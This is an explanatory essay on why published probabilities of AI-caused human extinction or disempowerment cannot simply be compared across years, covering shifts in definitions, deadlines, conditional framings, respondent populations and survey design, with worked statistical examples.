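# Comparing estimates of AI catastrophe across years when definitions, deadlines and respondents change

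## Why can the published estimates not simply be plotted by year?

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or another outcome of comparable scale. People in the field call it "p(doom)", a term that began on online forums in the late 2000s and reached the newspapers in 2023. Researchers, forecasters, executives and philosophers have all given estimates, but most of these are not repeated measurements of the same thing, so plotting them by date would not show a meaningful trend.

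Two of the better documented estimates come from surveys of different groups. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and their median answer was 5%. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* put a similar-looking question to people attending a summit on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future), and their median answer was 25%. Plotting these medians by year would make it look as if concern had grown fivefold in less than two and a half years.

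| | Autumn 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment |
| Cause | Future AI advances | None named |
| Deadline | None | Before 2100 |
| Respondents | Authors at six AI publication venues | Summit attendees |
| Answers | 1,321 | 59 |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 34.1% |

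Almost every row differs. The 2026 question never mentions AI, so a respondent could count a nuclear war or an engineered plague, and one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from knock-on effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most people at such a summit presumably had AI in mind anyway, in which case the wider question raised the median only a little, but nobody measured that. The deadline lowers the 2026 estimates, since "before 2100" excludes later disasters that the 2023 question counts. The 59 answers come only from attendees who agreed to let the organisers publish them.

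The biggest difference is probably in who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% bin and the mean was 50.5%. This is not evidence that opinion had risen tenfold since 2023. The paper attributes the difference first to the self-selected audience, then to the added word "unimpeded", the use of bins instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. It does not say how much each contributed, and it could not with only one survey on each side.

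### Where the numbers come from

Surveys of researchers come closest to a proper series. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024; the 2023 figure above comes from its third round. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the questions have stayed almost identical. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that the same questions go to a fresh sample each time, so a change in the average doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Suppose three researchers answer 5%, 5% and 20%, for an average of 10%. By the next round, one of the researchers who answered 5% has left the field and a newcomer answers 50%. The average is now 25% even though nobody has changed their mind, which is called a composition effect.

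A one-time survey of researchers gives an estimate for only one date, but it can still show what the estimate depends on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so the average in any such survey partly reflects how many of those experts it reaches. Some surveys cannot be plotted on the same axis as the others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* defines a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, which is far less severe than extinction, and reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of one. The 40% is a share of respondents but could easily be mistaken for a probability.

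Forecasting tournaments and expert panels ask participants for many probabilities at once, often with a reward for accuracy. The main ones here are the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. A panel in the strict sense puts the same questions to the same people each time. If one member goes from 5% to 8% and another from 20% to 17%, the average stays at 12.5%, so a cross-section would show no change, while a panel would show that both members changed their minds.

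*An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (Smith and Son, 2010) describes how the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey based at the research organisation NORC, moved from repeated cross-sections to a rolling panel design, which it first implemented in full in 2010. People drop out of panels, and if the unworried drop out faster, the composition effect returns. Changes in one person's answers are also hard to interpret. *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, by Smith and Stephenson, points out that asking someone the same question twice serves two distinct purposes, calculating measurement error and measuring true change. A person who answers 5% in March and 10% in April may have changed their mind, or their answers may vary that much from day to day even when their view stays the same.

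Tournament averages can also depend heavily on who takes part, because individual estimates vary so widely. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that, excluding answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of XPT estimates for AI extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Community surveys go to people who work on AI risk or belong to communities that discuss it. Examples are the 2026 summit survey and *Existential risk from AI survey results* from 2021. Each records what a community thought on a given date. As with any cross-sectional survey, a change between years may reflect a change in who responded. This problem is worse for community surveys because worry about AI is a large part of why people join.

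News reports favour statements by individuals. A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent ones. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Williams may disagree much less than their figures suggest, because Williams's figure assumes that nobody intervenes. Such statements can show change over time only when the same person answers the same question at two dates.

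Estimates also depend on who is asked. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of the big AI laboratories. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that the sample is unrepresentative, with safety teams over-represented.

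Lists that others compile from all of these sources have every problem above and can add copying errors. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on extinction risk, includes a warning that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary from entry to entry. A commenter on the 2021 *Existential risk from AI survey results* who kept a database of such estimates wrote that most of them "aren't directly comparable", but still compared them, advising readers to take the result with "oodles of salt".

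Details also get lost when estimates are reported and then listed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the body of the article gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. This would probably appear in a table as "Hinton, 10%", although he only declined to object to the number.

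### Averages, standard errors and conditions

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. Catastrophe estimates usually include many low answers and a few very high ones, which is how one question in 2023 could produce a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A chart that plots the median from one survey and the mean from the next can therefore show the estimate tripling even if nobody changed their mind.

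A standard error measures how far a sample's mean typically falls from the mean of the whole group by chance. For a simple random sample, it is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers around the mean) divided by the square root of the number of answers. In 2023 the standard deviation was 23 points across 1,321 answers, so the standard error is 23/√1321, or about 0.6 points. In 2026 it was 24.2 points across 59 answers, which gives about 3.2 points. The two means are 17.9 points apart, more than five times the standard error of the difference, so chance in sampling is a poor explanation for the gap. But the calculation can't show whether the two groups answered the same question, and it assumes random sampling, while the summit attendees who consented to publication are not a random sample of any population.

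A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first. In one ESPAI question, respondents suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then say how good or bad they expect the long-run result to be. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance this century, and catastrophe a 10% chance if HLMI arrives, should put catastrophe by that route at 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The same person could therefore accurately report either 10% or 5%, depending on whether the question assumes HLMI.

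### An accounting of observed change

The difference between two published figures is a sum of several things, only one of which is usually of interest:

> observed change = change of belief + changes in definition, deadline, condition, format, population and publication + sampling noise

Definition covers which outcomes and causes count. Format covers how people give their answers (in bins or as free numbers, for instance) and which average the publisher reports. Publication covers whether anyone states or reports an estimate at all. The equation is only a rough accounting, because the terms can interact and medians do not add up as neatly as means do. For example, a nearer deadline changes the estimate more for someone who expects disaster late than for someone who expects it soon.

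The opening pair of estimates differ by 20 points. Dropping the reference to AI increases the difference by an unknown amount, the 2100 deadline reduces it by another unknown amount, and the change of population very likely increases it by a lot. Because the sizes of these effects are unknown, we can't tell from the 20 points how much belief changed. The change could be large, zero, or even negative.

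An experiment can sometimes measure the effect of wording directly. In a split ballot, a random half of the sample gets one wording while the rest get another, so any gap beyond sampling noise must come from the wording. ESPAI routinely uses split ballots. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, and others about the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI. The medians were 5% and 10%, respectively. A reader who saw the first figure one year and the second the next would conclude that the estimated risk had doubled.

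### How a biased survey can still measure change

Critics of these surveys mostly attack the level, arguing that 5% or 10% is too high because of who replies or how the question reads. A survey with the wrong level can nonetheless get the change right. Suppose worried researchers reply more readily than others and this adds 4 points to the average every time. True averages of 5% and 8% then appear as 9% and 12%. Both readings are wrong, and the rise of 3 points is correct. In symbols, if the reading R is the group's real average belief B plus an error e, then

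> R₂ − R₁ = (B₂ − B₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

and the last bracket vanishes when the error stays the same. This is the constant-bias assumption. "Real" here refers to what the group believes. Whether the group is right about the future is another matter, and Grace and colleagues say themselves that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting.

The error also has to be constant in the right units. If an alarming question doubles every answer, instead of adding 4 points as the biased sample did, true averages of 5% and 8% become 10% and 16%. The measured rise is then 6 points when the true rise is 3, although the ratio between the years is unchanged. So "up by five points" is reliable only if the error adds the same number of points each year, and "doubled" only if it multiplies the average by the same factor. Evidence for one of these assumptions does not support the other.

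Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of ESPAI's extinction question inflates the answers. Even if that is right, an unchanged question may inflate every round alike and so not distort the trend. Another suspicion is that worried people are over-represented. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which is a fairly strong answer about the level in 2023. But a trend can also be distorted if the mix of respondents changes between rounds, and this is more of a concern. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six in 2023. Its response rate was 15% that year and 10% in the 2024 round, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The same article reports the survey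 team's view that staff of the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. That kind of error grows with time, so it does not cancel out when rounds are compared.

Survey researchers have a maxim: "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." Smith (2005) makes it his First Law in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, a NORC report, though the sentence may well be older. As in the accounting above, the reason is that when the measure and the date change together, we cannot use the data to separate their effects. In one of his examples, the coding of answers changed even though the question's wording did not. The Detroit Area Study asked residents an open-ended question in 1955 and again in 1971, and the answers seemed to show major shifts. When the 1971 coders re-sorted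 the 1955 answers by their own rules, the differences disappeared.

Smith adds a Second Law for cases where the wording stays the same but its meaning changes: "When constant measures produce non-constant measurement, change the measure to measure change." Between 1946 and 1950, when pollsters asked Americans whether the country would fight "another war" within ten years, respondents took the phrase to mean something like the Second World War. After the fighting in Korea began, pollsters had to write "world war" to keep asking the same thing. In such cases, Smith advises running the old and new versions side by side for a while so that later readers can convert one into the other.

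Even when a question's wording stays the same, respondents can change how they use the answer scale. *The measurement and control beta change*, from research on workplace questionnaires, distinguishes real change (alpha) from recalibration of the scale (beta) and from a change in what people understand the subject to be (gamma). Something like beta change could plausibly affect catastrophe estimates too. A researcher who had never attached a number to extinction might have written 5% in 2016 to mean "unlikely, but who knows", and after years of hearing colleagues discuss percentages might write 10% to mean much the same.

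### The trends that readers meet

People discussing the record repeatedly describe several apparent shifts, including a rise in the AI safety community's estimates after 2021. The commenter with the database already found the 2021 survey's figures "notably higher" than the estimates of the philosophers Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith, and by 2026 the summit's median was 25%.

Another reason is that the number of published estimates surged in 2023, when well-known people began to state personal percentages, which few had done before. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November, GPT-4 followed in March, and prominent scientists signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

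On the ESPAI question that assumes HLMI, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, during that supposed surge.

The median probability AI researchers gave to extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in the 2023 round to 10% in the 2024 round, as Portfolio reports. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so a chart plotted by publication date shows the doubling almost two years late. The chart also places the doubling in the same month as the newest apparent jump, a series of statements by current and former laboratory staff with deadlines of ten years or even three.

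## How much does the definition of catastrophe change the number?

A broader definition of catastrophe should produce a higher number. Every case of extinction is also a case of "extinction or permanent disempowerment", so a person who gives extinction a 5% probability has to give the broader outcome at least 5%. But the outcomes in use can only partly be ordered from narrow to broad, so a reader can't always tell whether a change of definition should raise or lower an estimate.

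| Outcome | Narrower outcomes it contains | A case that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal extinction | None | A few million people survive |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Extinction | A pandemic kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild |
| AI takeover | Most forms of permanent disempowerment | People release an AI-designed virus that kills everyone |
| Loss of most of the future's value | Extinction and most permanent disempowerment | AI systems take over and run the world well |
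| Death of 10% of humanity | Extinction | AI systems take permanent control without killing anybody |
| A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Extinction and the death of 10% of humanity | A bloodless takeover leaves the economy running |

These outcomes can't all be ranked in a single order because some are defined by the number of deaths and others by who controls the future and how good it is. Extinction is the extreme case on both scales, but an outcome short of extinction can be severe on one and not the other. An AI-designed virus could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in control, and AI systems could take permanent control without killing anyone. Neither event includes the other, so their definitions don't determine which is more probable, or by how much.

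AI takeover is especially hard to classify. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines it as a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, and says such a future might not be objectively terrible. Humans could also lose control without an identifiable takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of "gradual disempowerment" in which many parts of society drift away from human influence. Even the claim that extinction destroys most of the future's value depends on ethics, since someone who thinks AI successors could lead valuable lives might reject it.

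Some of the best-known estimates can't be placed in the order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who gave a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Amodei's phrase could mean extinction or a collapse from which civilisation recovers within a century.

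Definitions also change when people repeat estimates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction, but the definition it quotes from the same article covers all "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers gave a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but the question also counted permanent and severe disempowerment. The mistake is easy to make because Grace and colleagues put their own results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability concerns literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, because a number of respondents wrote in about other risks.

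### One person's answers under several definitions

Christiano, who used to lead language model alignment at OpenAI, gave two estimates on the Bankless podcast in spring 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover with "many, most humans dead" at perhaps 10–20%, and the overall chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at up to 50-50 (Fortune, 2023). Some listeners misunderstood these figures, so he published a list of separate estimates, in which "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

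| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans built | 15% |
| – by later systems that AI built | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Takeover (22%) and mass death (20%) have almost the same probability here, but they overlap in only 11 points, so the chance of at least one is 22 + 20 − 11, or 31%. The other 15 points of the 46% come from bad futures with neither, such as a permanent dystopia. This calculation assumes that all takeovers happen within the ten years, and Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability does fall there. Literal extinction, the narrowest outcome, isn't on the list, because by "most humans" he meant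 more than half.

A compiler who wants one figure for Christiano can therefore choose anything from 11% to 46% without misquoting him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, well above Bengio's 20%, though it warns that the meaning of "doom" varies between estimates. At 11%, he would have been listed next to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who is at 10%. The 46% includes cases where technology speeds up the world and something else then kills people, which Christiano said he would not call dying "from AI".

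He also told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. His estimates for different definitions therefore differ by no more than his answer to a single question might change from day to day. The differences are still informative, because he wrote the whole list at one time and made the parts add up.

### The randomised wording test

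Christiano's list shows how one careful person divides up the possibilities. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues used a split ballot to test three wordings on many AI researchers. All three asked about extinction or disempowerment, but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Wording | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% |
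| Caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% |
| Caused by "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the deadline, as logic requires, but the difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error and could be chance. The result for loss of control is incoherent. Any disaster caused by people failing to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so it counts under the general wording too. A war fought with AI weapons under full human control counts only under the general wording. The loss-of-control estimate should therefore be lower than the general one, but its mean was 3.2 points higher and its median was twice as high.

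The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, and the same reversal appeared in 2022, when the mean was 15.7% for the general wording (149 people) and 20.5% for the loss-of-control wording (162 people). The medians were again 5% and 10%.

Each respondent saw only one of these wordings, so no one contradicted themselves. But in a split ballot, a gap this large points to the wording as the cause. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to picture. Or some respondents may have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow from it, which would make the question conditional. The survey can't separate these explanations.

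AI Impacts argues that if one group puts the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, and another puts a more specific version of the risk at 5% or more, then researchers as a whole put the general risk at 5% or more. This follows if people's beliefs are coherent. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control wording implies a median of at least 10% for the general risk, and the 1,321 people who answered the general question directly gave a median of 5%, which weakens the inference.

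To convert an estimate of loss-of-control risk into an estimate of risk from AI advances in general, an analyst should multiply by at least 1, because the general risk includes loss of control. The test instead gives a factor of 0.84 using means (16.2/19.4) and 0.5 using medians. These factors may fairly predict what the same researchers would have answered if they had received the other wording, but they can't be correct for the risk itself.

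The two factors differ so much because a small change in responses can move the median a lot. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median doubled once that share passed half. The test also did not separate extinction from disempowerment, so it provides no factor for converting between the two, which is the conversion readers most often need.

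### Catastrophe at a million deaths

Estimates are far higher when the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how severe the harm would be by September 2030.

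Harm counted as "catastrophic" if it passed any one of several thresholds. These included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and qualitative outcomes such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" or a total surveillance state. Assuming governments and organisations add no further AI-specific safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

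The study's catastrophes are mostly a different kind of event from the one AI researchers put at 5% in 2023, so that 21.5% doesn't show a fourfold rise. Even with "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment", which hardly anyone proposes as routes to human extinction by 2030. The financial threshold also isn't far above damage that already occurs. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that in a year.

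We also can't extract an extinction estimate from the answers. The top level of harm runs from a $100 billion loss to an "existential threat to humanity", and the experts didn't say how they divided their points within it, so two experts who both wrote 15% could have had very different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds aren't equivalent. Lock-in of an authoritarian regime, for example, might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

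The 24 figures also can't be combined into one overall probability. Suppose 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if they always happened together, but about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent. The study did not collect estimates of this joint probability, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the figures don't come from a single group.

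Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters killing about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. A 10% estimate is nearly 30 times the top of that range. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the stricter definition, which must explain much of the gap. But the forecasters were also different people from the Delphi experts, who had chosen their own areas of concern, so the factor of 30 doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone.

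### Converting by ratio

One way to compare estimates that use different definitions is to find people who have estimated both outcomes and use the ratio of their answers. Christiano put the probability of takeover at 22% and of a badly damaged future at 46%, a ratio of 0.48. If someone else has published only a 31% estimate for a damaged future, multiplying it by 0.48 gives an estimate of about 15% for takeover.

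There is a small test of this prediction. One commenter on Christiano's list gave their own figures, 31% for doom and 24% for takeover, and remarked on how similar they were to his. The ratio method misses the takeover estimate by 9 points, even though these two people think alike on the subject. Larger disagreements produce larger errors. According to another commenter, Buterin has given 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, a ratio of at least 0.75. The commenter's own figures were 60% and 10%, a ratio of 0.17. An estimate of 40% for doom would become 30% or more for extinction by 2050 with Buterin's ratio, and 7% with the commenter's. (These ratios include the effect of the 2050 deadline as well as that of the narrower outcome.)

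The reason for the spread is that the ratio is itself a belief about AI. When outcome A is a part of outcome B,

> P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

so the ratio of extinction to doom is the chance that everyone dies, given doom. People disagree about this as much as they disagree about doom itself, and they can change their minds about it. Suppose a group gives takeover 20% and thinks extinction would follow half the time, which makes 10% for extinction. Three years later they still give takeover 20%, but now expect AI systems to spare humanity more often, so extinction would follow only a quarter of the time. Their estimate for extinction has fallen to 5%. An analyst who applies the old ratio to the new takeover figure will report 10% and conclude that nothing has changed.

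A change in respondents causes a similar error. If one respondent gives takeover 10% and extinction 1%, and another gives 50% and 40%, their averages are 30% and 20.5%, a ratio of 0.68. If the next survey reaches only people like the first respondent, multiplying their 10% for takeover by that ratio gives almost 7% for extinction, although they put it at 1%.

Asking each respondent both questions can also change the answers. If the ESPAI respondents had seen the general and loss-of-control wordings side by side, many would presumably have noticed that one includes the other and given the broader one at least as high a probability. A ratio from people who answered two questions, as in the 2021 survey of the AI safety community, may therefore not apply to people who saw only one.

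The ESPAI has a larger set of paired answers, because respondents received one of the three wordings of the extinction or disempowerment question as well as the overall-impact question. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, below the mean for extinction or disempowerment under every wording. Yet "extremely bad" is at least as broad, and the overall-impact question also assumes that HLMI exists, which ought to raise the figure. That question makes respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so a ratio between the two answers would reflect the difference in format as well as the difference in definition.

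Converting an estimate between definitions with a ratio can also fail arithmetically. A factor of 2 turns 60% into 120%, and an answer of zero has no usable ratio. When two outcomes only partly overlap, such as takeover and the death of 10% of humanity, the ratio isn't a conditional probability. The method is defensible when one outcome contains the other and the paired answers come from the same population at about the same date. Even then, the result should be a range calculated from the lowest and highest plausible individual ratios. If that range is as wide as 7% to 30%, only a very large change in belief will be detectable.

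### Comparing only identical wordings

The stricter remedy is to compare only estimates that answer the same question. This excludes the Harvard audience's answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, because the organisers had adapted the ESPAI question. It also excludes the 2026 summit survey and nearly everything that individuals have said in interviews, which leaves mostly the ESPAI's own rounds.

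Identical wording doesn't by itself make two estimates comparable. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general ESPAI question, word for word, to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, double that of the researchers surveyed in 2023, but their mean was 10.2%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Neither difference reflects a change in anyone's opinion. The models' answers varied far less, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Nor are the models' answers independent of earlier estimates. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what humans have already written, including published polls.

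When the wordings differ but one outcome contains the other, the direction of the change can still be useful. Suppose a population gives 10% to extinction or disempowerment in one year and 15% to literal extinction three years later. The narrower definition should have lowered the answer, so the rise is probably real and, if anything, understated. The ESPAI wording test weakens this argument, because a narrower question there raised the mean by about 3 points in 2023 and 5 in 2022, so the wording alone could produce a rise of that size.

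## How can estimates with different deadlines and conditions be compared?

Two people who agree on what counts as a catastrophe and on how dangerous advanced AI would be can still give very different percentages if one is thinking about this century and the other about the next ten years. Catastrophe estimates come in four forms, and each can change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous people think the technology is.

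| Form | Example | What else can move the number |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed date | "Before 2100", in the 2026 summit survey | People expect advanced AI sooner or later than they did |
| Within a rolling window | "Within the next 100 years", in one ESPAI wording | The same, and the passing of time itself |
| At any time | The ESPAI wording without a deadline | People change their minds about whether advanced AI will ever arrive |
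| Conditional on arrival | The ESPAI overall-impact question, which assumes HLMI | People expect HLMI to arrive in a better or worse-prepared world |

Converting one form into another takes extra information, mainly about when the person expects advanced AI to arrive.

### From arrival to catastrophe

Suppose AI can cause a catastrophe only after it reaches some level, such as HLMI. Any catastrophe by a date T must then follow an arrival in some earlier year, and we can add up the possibilities:

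> P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(arrival in year t) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival in year t)

The sum runs over every year t up to T. It becomes much simpler if the risk is the same whatever the year of arrival, and if the catastrophe comes at once or never:

> P(catastrophe by T) = P(arrival by T) × conditional risk

Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Their estimate for catastrophe by 2100 is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If a few years of fast progress raise their probability of arrival by 2100 to 90%, the estimate rises to 18%. It has almost doubled, although their view of how dangerous AI would be once built hasn't changed.

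The same formula covers estimates with no deadline, because "arrival by T" becomes "arrival ever" as T moves further into the future. Someone who is certain that HLMI will eventually arrive should therefore give the same answer to the any-time question and the conditional one.

The short version of the formula ignores the lag between arrival and catastrophe. Suppose the 20% risk is spread evenly over the 20 years after arrival, at one percentage point a year, and someone gives a 25% chance to arrival in 2050, 25% to arrival in 2090 and 50% to no arrival this century. The short version gives a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100, while the full sum gives 7.5%, because half of the risk from a 2090 arrival falls after 2100. If people expect HLMI around the middle of the century, a lag of a few years hardly matters to an estimate for 2100, but it could matter a great deal to one with a ten-year deadline.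 Both versions also leave out disasters that systems well short of HLMI could cause, such as a pandemic from a virus they helped design.

Conditional risk can also depend on the date, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if HLMI arrives before 2040 and 10% if it arrives later this century. They first assign a 20% chance to the early period and 60% to the later one, which gives a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. They then change those chances to 60% and 30%, which gives 21%. Their probability of arrival by 2100 rises only from 80% to 90%, so an analyst who assumed a fixed conditional risk of 15% would have predicted a rise from 12% to 13.5%.

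Changed expectations about when HLMI will arrive can explain only a limited rise in estimates for 2100. Portfolio reports that the ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI was already 2061 in the 2016 round and has since moved to 2042. If we treat the researchers' combined forecast as one person's belief, arrival by 2100 was at least 50% likely from the start, and that probability can't exceed 100%. Earlier arrival could therefore at most double an estimate for 2100, provided the conditional risk doesn't depend on the arrival date. The effect can be far larger for short deadlines. Someone who raises the chance of arrival within ten years from 2% to 40% should multiply their ten-year catastrophe estimate by 20.

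The forecast date of AI's "arrival" depends on how arrival is defined. In the 2024 ESPAI, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI but 2098 for the automation of all occupations, and the survey team doesn't know why the two are so far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a corresponding gap of more than 69 years in an earlier round. It also describes HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is less demanding than the ESPAI's definition of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

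With a conditional risk of 20%, the HLMI date would imply a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2042, and the full-automation date would imply the same chance by 2098. But keeping the 20% fixed while changing the milestone is a mistake. Someone who believes in a 10% risk by 2100 might combine an 80% chance of arrival with a 12.5% conditional risk for a milestone they expect soon, or a 50% chance with a 20% risk for one they expect later. If an analyst multiplies the arrival probability from one survey by the conditional risk from another that used a different milestone, the product may be a number that nobody believes.

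Multiplying survey averages can also give the wrong result. Suppose one respondent gives a 90% chance that HLMI arrives and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes 36%. Another gives 10% and 2%, which makes 0.2%. Their average estimate of catastrophe is 18.1%, but multiplying the average arrival probability (50%) by the average conditional risk (21%) gives only 10.5%. The product is too low because the respondent who thinks HLMI is more likely also gives the higher conditional risk. An analyst therefore needs each respondent's pair of answers, so that they can be multiplied before averaging.

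### Fixed dates and rolling windows

An estimate for a rolling window can rise as time passes even if the respondent's beliefs stay the same. For example, someone might have been certain since 2016 that HLMI will arrive in 2035, with a 20% chance of catastrophe in that year and no danger otherwise. Asked about "the next ten years", this person would answer 0% in 2016 and 20% in 2026, because the window would then include 2035. Asked about the risk by 2100, they would answer 20% both times.

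If a question about the next 100 years is asked again a year later, only 1% of the period it covers has changed, compared with 10% for a question about the next ten years.

Fixed-date estimates tend to drift the other way, because the people answering have survived part of the period. Suppose someone gives 10% for catastrophe by 2100, and one point of that falls in the next ten years. If the ten years pass safely and their other beliefs stay the same, the new estimate should be

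> (10% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) = 9.1%

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe by a fixed date should fall slightly from one survey to the next even if nobody changes their mind, because less time remains before the deadline. If the estimates stay the same, people have become slightly more worried about the remaining years. Over the two or three years that usually separate surveys, the expected fall is a fraction of a percentage point for most people, but it is larger for anyone who expected the danger to come very soon.

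When one survey uses a fixed date and another a rolling window, it helps to convert the window to a calendar year. "Within the next 100 years", asked in 2023, runs to 2123. That includes 23 years that "before 2100" leaves out, so someone answering both questions should give at least as high a probability for the 100-year window. How much higher depends on how much danger they see in those extra years.

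### Spreading a risk evenly over time

A common way to convert between deadlines is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of catastrophe is the same in every year that humanity reaches. If the probability is p over n years, then over m years it is

> 1 − (1 − p)^(m/n)

If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk over 100 years converts to 1 − 0.9^0.5, or 5.1%, over 50 years. This conversion seems harmless, since half the time gives about half the risk. Extending a short deadline can raise the estimate sharply, however. A 10% risk over the ten years from 2026 becomes 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, by 2100.

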